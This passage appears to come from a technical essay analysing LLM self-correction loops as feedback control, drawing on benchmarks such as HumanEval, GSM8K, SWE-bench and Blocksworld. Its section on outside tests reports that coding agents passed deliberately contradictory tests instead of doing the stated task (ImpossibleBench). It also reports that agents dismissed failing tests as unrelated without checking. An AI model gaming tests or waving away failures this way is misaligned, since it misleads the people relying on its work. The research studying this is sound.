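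In the example with the descending list, the trace showed that the program started at index 4, found that 1 is less than 2, and returned 4. GPT-4o compared these steps with the description, judged them correct, and did not change the program.

The table shows average scores across HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench after two rounds.

| Model | First attempt | Bare verdict | Failure details | Trace, no verdict |
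|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.7 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 63.6 |

Traces gave the best result of the three kinds of feedback for every model, probably because a trace contains only facts about what the program did. The model may still misjudge those facts, but no false expected value leads it toward a particular wrong program. The model compares the trace with a reference, the user's problem description, much as it did with the database queries in the previous section.

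The gains over the first attempt were small, and two of the four models ended slightly below where they started. The main benefit of traces was avoiding harm. Where most programs were wrong, leaving out the verdict led to smaller gains. On LiveCodeBench's medium problems, GPT-4o gained 1.8 points from traces and 6.9 from bare verdicts after two rounds, even though 30 percent of the initial verdicts against its programs were mistaken.

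Prompt wording may explain part of the difference. The trace prompt told the model to restate the program if it was correct. The prompts that followed a failed test gave the model a similar option on HumanEval and MBPP, but on LiveCodeBench they only told it to fix the bug.

### Tests written by coding agents in 2026

Newer agents also write tests that reject correct work. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues, then ran those tests on more than 82,000 patches from various agents. Each issue's official tests determined which patches counted as correct.

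| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected, % | Correct patches accepted, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 |

The base-rate problem therefore remains. If more than about 64 percent of the patches on such issues were right, most alarms from GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be false (counting as an alarm every correct patch that the tests did not accept). Lu and colleagues removed the issues easiest to test, so these agents probably do better on ordinary work.

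In one of their examples, the issue was a request for a web server to accept several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error when the setting was empty, which was not part of the request. The test failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix, as a good test should, but it accepted only 49 percent of the correct patches.

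A model can learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on examples of test writing, chosen partly for how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The share of SWE-bench Verified bugs it repaired rose from 67.5 to 71.8 percent. Most of that gain may come from practice at writing tests in general, because with equal amounts of data, this way of choosing examples added less than one percentage point over a simpler rule.

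The illustration for GPT-4o assumed that tests and programs go wrong independently. When one agent writes both, a single misreading can produce a wrong program and a test that the program passes. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each followed by hidden tests whose results the agents never saw. Stages passed the hidden tests 52.7 percent of the time when the agent's last test of its own had passed, and 45.2 percent of the time when it had failed. The agents' own results therefore carried little information about whether the work was right.

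This weakness is partly a selection effect, since agents tend to keep working until their tests pass. But in 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent's checks covered every stated requirement and passed, and no earlier failure was involved. Over half of these failures came from faulty logic or a misread specification. Wang and colleagues examined 60 such stages, and in 34 of them the specification explicitly stated the first behaviour the agent got wrong.

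The agents in this experiment were much less inclined than GPT-4o to trust a failing test over their own judgment. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, agents dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. They had run the same test on the code from before the stage in only 23 of those cases, though this would have settled whether the failure was old. Dismissing a failure can be sensible when the test is unreliable, but doing so without checking removes external feedback from the loop.

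Writing tests after the fix may add to the shared errors. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), agents write most of their tests in this order, and few runs show a test failing before the fix and passing after it. An agent that has just written a program may copy the program's behaviour into the expected output. The same study found that agents' tests caught 68 percent of small bugs planted in the patched code, compared with 46 percent for the projects' existing tests in the same files. This is a good result, but it measures whether a test detects a change in behaviour, and a test that records wrong behaviour would detect changes too.

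Tests from the project itself are a somewhat better guide. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs of a Qwen model. The patch was right 72 percent of the time when the agent had run the test file that the hidden tests belonged to, and 60 percent of the time when it had run only its own script, although there were only about 45 runs of the second kind.

### Printing instead of checking

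Much of the code that agents put in test files prints values instead of checking them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified. The five models that wrote enough test files to compare produced about 44,000 statements that print a value from the running program and about 8,800 assertions, which compare a value with an expectation and fail if the two do not match. These agents mostly looked at what the code did and made the comparison themselves, which is close to trace feedback without a verdict.

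Writing test files seemed to make little difference to how many tasks the agents solved. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4 percent of tasks and solved 71.8 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6 percent and solved 74.4 percent. Chen, Peng and colleagues then asked two models to write more test files and two others to write none. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. The two told to write none solved 9 and 13 fewer tasks, so writing tests may still help slightly. All the agents could still run existing tests and short commands, so the experiment doesn't show that running code is useless.

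Mocks can also remove outside feedback from a test. A mock stands in for a slow or unavailable component, such as a payment service, and returns whatever the test's author wrote. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, and warned that such tests may be less effective at validating real interactions. If the model wrote both the mock's reply and the expected output, the test still checks the code between them, but it would not detect a change in the real service.

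A test may also measure the wrong variable. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster. Only 11 percent of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. When the researchers reran 30 fixes that projects had accepted, 9 produced no significant speedup or made the software slower, and the tests supplied with the fixes could not have revealed this.

### Outside tests that contradict the task

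Tests from outside the model can also be wrong. In most benchmarks, a program that does what the description asks also passes the tests, so an agent's success does not show whether it corrects its code to match the description or to pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the description and told agents to follow the description. Any program that passed had therefore departed from the task.

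GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result had been changed, but only 2.9 percent of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. For many of the SWE-bench tasks, then, the loop's reference state was "tests pass" rather than "task done", despite the instructions. Like Powers's human subjects, the agent did not always adopt the instruction it was given as its reference.

The wording of the instruction still had a large effect. In another version of LiveCodeBench, where the altered test suites contained contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92 percent under a loose prompt to 1 percent under a strict one with instructions to stop and report faulty tests. Under the strict prompt, OpenAI's o3 had a pass rate of 33 percent.

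Letting models resubmit after seeing reports of failed tests raised their average pass rate from 80 to 83 percent on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33 to 38 percent on self-contradictory ones. An error signal helps an agent get closer to whatever reference produced it. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the loop by flagging a task for a human, GPT-5's pass rate on the self-contradictory tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent.

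Less blatant conflicts occur in real benchmarks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for tests so strict that they reject correct solutions, and flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in SWE-bench Pro. On the flagged tasks, 61 percent of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed after a model relaxed those tests. Relaxing a test can also let wrong patches through, so the share of these patches that were wrongly rejected may be smaller than 61 percent. Still, some of the 8 to 12 points that agents gained from answer-key tests in the *ExecCritic* experiment may have come from learning requirements missing from the bug reports.

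## Rereading an answer with no outside signal

In intrinsic self-correction, a model answers a question, receives a fixed prompt to review its answer, and answers again. Unlike an agent that writes and runs its own tests, the model gets no feedback from an interpreter. The prompt is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model can find a mistake only by rereading its own text.

In 2023, several papers reported large gains from loops that seemed to use no outside signal. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reran two of the methods and found that the gains depended on the answer key. The models tested are long out of date, but the same mistake is easy to make with newer ones.

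### The answer key as a hidden comparator

Most of the experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the software compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop once the answer was right. In the other, there was no such check, and the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

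| | First answer | Key stops the loop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

The software used the answer key only to choose which answers to send back for review, and never showed the model a right answer. The model was therefore asked to find problems only in wrong answers. Without the key, it was asked to find problems in right answers too. One GSM8K problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats 2 yogurts a day and 4 yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation and ended up with a wrong answer.

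*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses GPT-4's scores on 200 GSM8K problems to work out how many answers must have changed. GPT-4 got 191 problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision without the answer key. Revision must therefore have made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong, depending on how many of the 9 wrong answers it corrected. With the key, GPT-4 revised only wrong answers, so it must have corrected exactly four to reach 195.

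On multiple-choice questions, the verdict also helps by ruling out an option. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each rejected answer on CommonSenseQA with a random guess among the options it had not yet tried, it would have found the right option within two rounds for half of the questions it first missed. Its score would have risen from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, compared with the measured score of 89.7 percent.

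Much of GPT-3.5's drop to 38.1 percent without the answer key came from the wording of the prompt. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replaced the request to find problems with a neutral request to verify the answer, and set the sampling temperature to zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy then rose from 75.9 percent to 76.0 when it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.5 when it gave its reasons first. The neutral prompt mainly prevented the drop in accuracy. If the test used the same 1,221 questions as Huang's, the gains amount to one question and seven questions, though the paper presents them as evidence of intrinsic self-correction.

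Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one of the methods that Huang and colleagues examined, is still influential among builders of agents. After each failed attempt, the agent writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the software compared each answer with the answer key and let the agent retry only the questions it had failed. When the prompt also included the relevant passages, accuracy rose by 14 points. The paper describes this as correction "without access to the ground truth answer". The agent never read the correct answers, but the software used them to decide which questions it could retry.

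Shinn and colleagues also let agents retry without reflections, and reported that this solved none of the failed questions. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini on 100 HotPotQA questions, allowing up to five attempts and stopping at the first success. This time, plain retries raised the score from 36 to 50 percent, and retries with reflections reached 49. The answer key and the extra attempts were enough to produce the whole gain. Reflections do help some agents. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4 nano solved 55 percent of tasks with reflections and 39 percent with plain retries, although another model did slightly worse with reflections. In all these runs, though, something outside the model had already established that the agent had failed before it reflected.

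### Broken answers and repaired answers

A model with two states, right and wrong, makes the role of the key exact. Let p be the share of answers that are right. The error introduction rate, EIR, is the share of right answers that one round of revision makes wrong. The error correction rate, ECR, is the share of wrong answers that it makes right. After one round,

next p = p(1 − EIR) + (1 − p)ECR

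The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the repaired ones. (In the formula for debugging without test runs, ECR was d·f and EIR was m·b.) Subtracting p from both sides gives the change in accuracy, (1 − p)ECR − p·EIR, which is positive only when

ECR/EIR > p/(1 − p)

At 50 percent initial accuracy, revision raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. At 90 percent, the correction rate has to be more than nine times the breakage rate, and at GPT-4's 95.5 percent, more than 21 times.

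If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, which happens at

p* = ECR/(ECR + EIR)

Each round multiplies the accuracy's distance from p* by 1 − EIR − ECR. If EIR is 0.02 and ECR is 0.10, a model that starts at 90 percent keeps 88.2 points of right answers and gains 1 point from repairs, so it falls to 89.2 percent. Further rounds move it toward p*, which is 0.10/0.12, or 83.3 percent. The table also shows a model with the same rates that starts at 60 percent.

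| Rounds | Starting at 90% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2 | 62.8 |
| 2 | 88.5 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 71.0 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 76.8 |
| Limit | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The loop is stable because accuracy approaches the same value whether it starts above or below it. That value depends on how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones, so it need not be 100 percent. If an answer key stops the loop whenever the answer is right, EIR becomes zero and accuracy approaches 100 percent, even if the model is no better at correcting mistakes. The model that fell from 90 to 89.2 percent would instead rise to 91, then 91.9, and so on.

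Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived these equations in other notation and compared them with five rounds of revision by eight models. Rates measured in one round predicted the later rounds well. In what amounts to a disturbance test, they also chose which first answers to feed back to Llama 3 8B, setting its starting accuracy anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Its accuracy ended at the same value every time, even when all the starting answers were right.

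A loop can return to one accuracy after a push without comparing anything, so the return alone does not show negative feedback. Suppose a model ignores its earlier answer and answers afresh every round, with an 80 percent chance of being right. Its ECR is 0.8, its EIR is 0.2, and its accuracy returns to 80 percent in a single round from any starting point. A better sign of correction is a resting point above the accuracy of a fresh attempt, because the model can reach it only if it can to some extent tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

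Some revisions look like fresh attempts at the problem. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models their own wrong solutions to some of the more complex GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10 percent of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet when asked in a separate prompt to verify and correct them, it repaired 29 percent. Li suggests that models can repair an error by solving the problem again, without recognising the error. GPT-3.5 flagged 82 percent of its wrong solutions and repaired 27 percent. Li does not report how many right solutions it would have flagged, so it may tend to flag solutions whether or not they are wrong.

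Adding the model's own guess about which step was wrong to the prompt did not reliably help either. Claude's repair rate fell from 29 to 13 percent and GPT-3.5's from 27 to 15 percent. DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 in the paper's results, which contradicts the paper's claim that these hints hurt all three models.

The assumption of constant rates doesn't always hold. Models tend to fix easy mistakes first, leaving harder ones for later rounds. If DeepSeek had repaired 16.7 percent of its remaining errors in each round, it would have repaired about 42 percent after three rounds, but it repaired only 20 percent in Li's three-round version. The rates also depend on what else is in the context. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included another model's material, which was meant to help, it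 broke 100.

### Why accurate models have little room to gain

DeepSeek solved 94 percent of Li's problems at the first attempt, so a repair rate of 16.7 percent would raise its accuracy only if revision broke fewer than about 1.1 percent of its right answers. GPT-3.5, which solved 66 percent and repaired 27 percent of the rest, could break up to 13.6 percent of its right answers before losing accuracy. Li suggests that DeepSeek's errors are harder to repair because more of them come from misreading the problem than from slips in arithmetic. This is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek made only 30, too few to show that its repair rate is really lower.

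In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) named the two rates and measured them in newer models. They describe self-correction as a control loop in which the same model is both the controller and the system being controlled. They tested the models on GSM8K; MATH, a set of competition problems; and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Repeated revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged for o4-mini, and lowered it for GPT-5 and several other models.

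The models that avoided a loss all had an EIR below 0.5 percent. Liu and Meng present this as a sharp boundary, but in the two-state model the boundary depends on starting accuracy and ECR. With an EIR of 0.5 percent, a model needs an ECR above 4.5 percent to improve if it starts at 90 percent accuracy, but above only about 0.3 percent if it starts at 35 percent. The 0.5 percent boundary probably reflects how well these models already did on these questions.

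Liu and Meng also tested a prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first. Its EIR fell from 2 percent to zero, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. An EIR of 2 percent can lower accuracy by at most 2 points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. With an EIR of zero, accuracy would eventually settle at 100 percent, but a gain of 0.2 points means it was barely rising. The prompt seems to have made the model keep its answers rather than correct them. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent harm, but that real gains need a higher ECR, which probably has to come from training.

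### When the prompt contains the test

Rereading has worked better on some other tasks. In Madaan, Tandon and colleagues' *Self-Refine* (2023), a model writes a draft, then criticises and rewrites it for up to four rounds. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first ones about three times in four. GPT-4's maths score barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1 percent.

ChatGPT's maths score rose by the same 0.2 points, to 75.0. About 25 percent of its first answers were wrong, but its feedback on 94 percent of the problems was that everything looked good, so it flagged at most about a quarter of the wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 points.

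Some of the large gains are better explained by an incomplete first prompt than by self-correction. In one Self-Refine task, ChatGPT had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and its score rose from 44 to 67 percent after revision. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly require all of the concepts, while the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones, so the model received part of its reference only in the second step. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 percent. The same self-correction procedure then lowered the score to 75.1 percent, even though the prompt and the draft contained everything the model needed to find missing concepts.

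The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces self-correction in general tasks, except in those with unusually favourable properties, such as an answer that splits into parts. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on one such task, solving SAT problems. A SAT problem gives a logical formula made of many short conditions and asks for true or false values that satisfy all of them. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set takes only a pass through the conditions, all of which are in the prompt.

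The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE, a set of expert-level exam questions. All figures are percentages. The resting points assume that the rates from a single round would continue.

| Model and task | First answer | After review | ECR | EIR | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 73.7 | 0 | 100 |
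| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 65.0 | 49.7 | 6.1 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0 | 34.5 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 77.3 | 14 |

On SAT, Claude corrected almost three-quarters of its wrong answers and turned none of its right answers into wrong ones. A model that just solved each formula again would probably have gotten some of those right answers wrong. The formula served as the reference and the written answer as the measurement, and the model compared them well enough to improve the answer. This is negative feedback with no outside signal after the prompt. Mistral gained 30 points even though its EIR was 6.1 percent, twelve times Liu and Meng's boundary, because most of its first answers were wrong.

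On the HLE questions, the same Claude model abandoned 77 percent of its right answers. After review, it was right on 23 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly and 12 percent of those it had first answered incorrectly, so whether its final answer was right depended only weakly on whether its first one was. The tasks are not strictly comparable, because the BBEH and HLE prompts asked for a written critique before the revision and the SAT prompt did not.

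Claude sometimes seemed to revise by reflex. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### A control loop with an internal sensor

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built a self-correction loop out of parts named after those of a control system. The "sensor" is a detector that uses only GPT-4's own output. It samples five solutions and counts how many disagree with the majority, asks the model how confident it is in each step, and asks whether each step follows from the one before. A weighted sum gives a severity score between 0 and 1:

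s = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × lowest confidence, inverted + 0.25 × (1 if any step fails the logic check)

In one problem, a shop takes 20 percent off a price and then another 15 percent off the reduced price. GPT-4 added the two discounts and answered 35 percent. Two of the five samples disagreed with the majority, the model rated its confidence in the addition at 35 out of 100, and the logic check failed. The harness weights disagreement by 0.4, lack of confidence by 0.35 and a failed logic check by 0.25, so the score was 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25, or about 0.64. Any score above 0.3 triggers a repair, so the harness sent a prompt explaining that the second discount applies to the reduced price, and the model correctly answered 32 percent. The harness also restores the previous version if a revision raises the score by more than 0.1.

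This loop raised accuracy from 58.4 to 79.8 percent on a benchmark that Wu and colleagues made for the purpose. Errors are easier to detect on this benchmark than usual, because 360 of its 440 tasks contain an error that GPT-4 planted on request. A detector that flagged every task would be right on 82 percent of them. A planted error may also be easier to spot than one of the model's own. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) describe in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* how models reliably fix an error attributed to an outside source but miss the same error in their own output.

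Wu and colleagues also report 41 percent less "overshoot", meaning revisions that make an answer worse, than the best rival method. But they count an overshoot when the detector's severity score rises, and the same score controls the loop. If a revision makes a correct answer wrong and the detector misses the error, the harness keeps the wrong answer and the overshoot rate does not change.

The reported accuracies allow a check that does not depend on the detector. CyberCorrect repaired 68.7 percent of the answers that were wrong at first, which on its own would have raised accuracy to 87.0 percent. Final accuracy was 79.8 percent, so about 7.2 percent of all tasks must have gone from right to wrong. The same calculation gives 9.1 percent for the rival. CyberCorrect therefore broke about a fifth fewer right answers than the rival, rather than 41 percent fewer.

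Results on ordinary questions, with no planted errors, are better evidence that an internal sensor can help. CyberCorrect raised GPT-4's accuracy from 51.8 to 59.6 percent on MATH and from 72.6 to 81.4 percent on StrategyQA. But it used almost 15 model calls per task on its own benchmark, and its MATH and StrategyQA results aren't compared with a majority vote. This comparison matters because a majority vote can do better than a more elaborate method with the same number of responses. In one of Huang's experiments on GSM8K, a majority vote over nine independent GPT-3.5 responses scored 88.2 percent, while copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other scored 83.0 percent with nine responses.

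Much of CyberCorrect's benefit may come from sampling. A version that used less compute and detected errors only through disagreement among samples still reached 77.9 percent on the main benchmark. Disagreement measures how much the model's answers vary, which a single answer cannot show. It can reveal a slip that the model makes in two attempts out of five, but not a misreading that it repeats in all five. The forecast heater had the same weakness, because it would have produced the same forecast however often it repeated the calculation.

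### More computation without more evidence

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer in the first place. Information theory offers a more exact form of this objection. Let X be the prompt, Y the model's first answer, and W a fact about the world, such as the date of a battle. The model produces Y from X, its fixed weights and some random numbers used in sampling. The random numbers have nothing to do with the battle. Once X and the weights are known, then, Y contains no further information about W:

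I(W; Y | X, weights) = 0

The same is true of any review of Y that the model then writes. A search result is different, because its content depends on what someone else recorded about the battle. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) extends the argument to confidence. If a model's reviews share blind spots, their agreement partly reflects those blind spots, and a model that grows surer with each review has not gained independent evidence.

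The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that rereading is useless. The text of a maths problem already determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner would need nothing else. By this measure, the answer key adds no information about a GSM8K problem, yet using it to decide when to stop the loop turned GPT-4's drop in accuracy into a gain. Real models often fail to work out everything that their prompts and weights imply, and further computation can help them work out some of the rest.

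Liu and colleagues compare self-correction to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and written text lets it carry intermediate results forward. Their results suggest that the two techniques can be interchangeable. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 percent on CommonSenseQA when it answered without reasoning. When it then reviewed its answers, giving reasons first, its score rose to 75.92 percent. It got the same score when it reasoned before its first answer and skipped the review.

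A review should help more when a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid. In another GSM8K problem, Christina invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 took a quarter off the 16 guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags instead of 12. When it reviewed its answer, the model found that it had misused the 0.75 and corrected the total. It needed no new facts because the problem and the faulty working were both in its context.

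When a fact is missing from the prompt, a model rereading its answer can draw only on what it learned in training. A model that writes the wrong year for a battle may produce the right one on a second attempt if it learned the date.

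## Plans and puzzles checked by a verifier or by the model itself

For some puzzles, the prompt contains everything needed to check an answer. A short program can apply the rules to any proposed solution, and it is a sound verifier if it never accepts a wrong one. A model could do the same check, because it has the rules and the solution in its context. Comparing their results shows how well a model can check a solution against the rules when the verifier has no information that the model lacks.

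In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) ran this comparison on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The scores are out of date, but the experiment separates the parts of the loop unusually well.

### The puzzles and their verifiers

In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The verifier evaluates the expression with SymPy, a mathematics library, and checks that it uses the right numbers. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network with a fixed number of colours so that no two linked points match. The verifier checks each link in turn.

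In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement of stacks to another. The verifier, VAL, is a standard plan checker that steps through the plan and tests whether each action is allowed and whether the last one reaches the goal. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action.

GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds per problem. In the self-critic condition, the harness used a separate query to ask GPT-4 whether its solution was right and, if not, what was wrong. It then added any rejected solution and its critique to the next prompt. In other conditions, the sound verifier checked the solution instead and returned a bare verdict, the first error or every error, depending on the condition. In the resampling condition, as with the fresh programs in the debugging experiments, the harness sent the original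 prompt again until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | One attempt | Self-critic | Verifier, bare verdict | Verifier, first error | Verifier, all errors | Resampling, 15 tries | Resampling, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
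| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

### How the self-critic fails

A critic can accept a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Stechly and colleagues measured both rates on a mixture of GPT-4's own solutions and solutions they constructed. They also tried prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict. All figures are percentages.

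| | False positives | False negatives | False positives, step by step | False negatives, step by step | Problems solved, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4 | 20.7 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 32 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5 | 95.8 | 10.7 | 60.2 | 0 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6 | 15.5 | 7.6 | 23.9 | 53 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5 | 97.1 | 3.2 | 72.8 | 5 |

GPT-4 judged colourings correctly 72 percent of the time, but it would have scored 76 percent by rejecting every one. In the loop, it rejected nearly all the correct colourings it had found and replaced them with worse ones. When it reviewed 100 correct colourings, 72 of its critiques cited a link that did not exist, even though the prompt listed the links.

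In Game of 24, the error rates were much lower, but the loop still did no better than a single attempt. Only about one first guess in 20 was right, so at the rates in the table, the critic would accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones from 100 guesses. GPT-4 also judged its own expressions less accurately (71 percent of verdicts right) than the constructed ones. Its critiques could also be misleading. For the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, it once recommended (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53.

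Step-by-step checking nearly eliminated false positives in Game of 24 and raised the score from 3 to 32 percent, close to the 38 percent reached with the verifier's error reports. Here the model worked as its own comparator, although the checks needed 17 times as many output tokens. The same change helped little or not at all in the other puzzles.

### Correction or selection?

A verifier can raise the score without any learning, so a rising score doesn't prove that the model is learning from its errors. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 0.3 chance of being right, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.03. In the other 97 percent of cases, at least one attempt is right, and a sound verifier picks it out. The score rises even though the loop never uses the content of an error and the tenth attempt is no more likely to be right than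 the first.

Resampling relies on this arithmetic, and on three of the four puzzles it did about as well as any kind of feedback. On Game of 24 with 15 tries it trailed by 8 to 10 points, a gap that could be chance with 100 problems. The benefit on the other three puzzles therefore seems to come from selection. Stechly and colleagues also replaced the verifier with a majority vote over 15 answers, which scored 6, 14, 42 and 4 percent, almost the same as one attempt. GPT-4's guesses often included a right answer, but the vote didn't select it. An answer key that stops a loop, as in the maths experiments of the previous section, selects answers in the same way as the verifier.

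Selection can find a correct plan only if the model writes one, so the gain from extra attempts depends on how the chance of success varies across problems. The 97 percent figure assumes that every problem has a 0.3 chance of success per attempt. If a third of the problems had a 0.9 chance and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.3, but ten attempts would solve only 33 percent of the problems. GPT-4 was somewhere between these two cases. If every Blocksworld problem had had the average 40 percent chance, 15 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, but they solved 68 percent.

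Error reports can help with the remaining problems if they change what the model writes, as they did in Blocksworld. The score was 60 percent with bare verdicts, 68 with resampling and 87 when VAL reported the first error. The 27-point gap between bare verdicts and first-error reports is too large to dismiss as noise, although Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback made very little difference. VAL's report identifies the first action that cannot be carried out, which may have let GPT-4 keep the plan up to that point and rework the rest. Equivalent reports did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names.

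In a Game of 24 transcript, one of the verifier's reports helped GPT-4 and several did not. GPT-4 had to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6. After the verifier reported that an expression had left out a 1, the next three expressions all used the right numbers. They came to 15, 18 and 17, and reporting these results to GPT-4 did not bring it steadily closer to 24. The gap between 17 and 24 is a measured error in the cybernetic sense, but it gives little guidance because an expression worth 23 may be no nearer to a solution than one worth 15.

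GPT-4 gave a correct answer, (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, on its third attempt, but the verifier, though sound, rejected it as malformed, apparently because the reply included a sentence of English. GPT-4 succeeded on its eighth attempt.

### Resampling and the 1943 definition

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required that signals from the goal direct behaviour toward it. Resampling behind a sound verifier arguably meets this requirement, because the verifier compares each answer with the goal and its verdict decides whether the loop acts again. The loop would also pass a disturbance test. If someone replaced an accepted plan with a broken one and restarted the check, the harness would reject the broken plan and keep sampling until it had another valid one.

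However, the verdict has no influence on what the model tries next. The process is like a heater that sets the room to a random temperature every 15 minutes and stops when the thermometer reads 20 degrees. It would reach 20 eventually, and it would start again after someone opened a window. But unlike an ordinary thermostat, it would not use the error to move the temperature in the right direction.

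The first case seems to be stronger evidence of negative feedback in the whole system, and the second of negative feedback in the model. In the first case, the model, harness and verifier together change their output because of an error and stop changing it when the error is gone, which is negative feedback in a very weak form. The model itself receives the same prompt every time and corrects nothing. With VAL's error reports in Blocksworld, the model's next attempt also depends on the error, so the description fits both the model and the whole system.

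### A bank of outside critics

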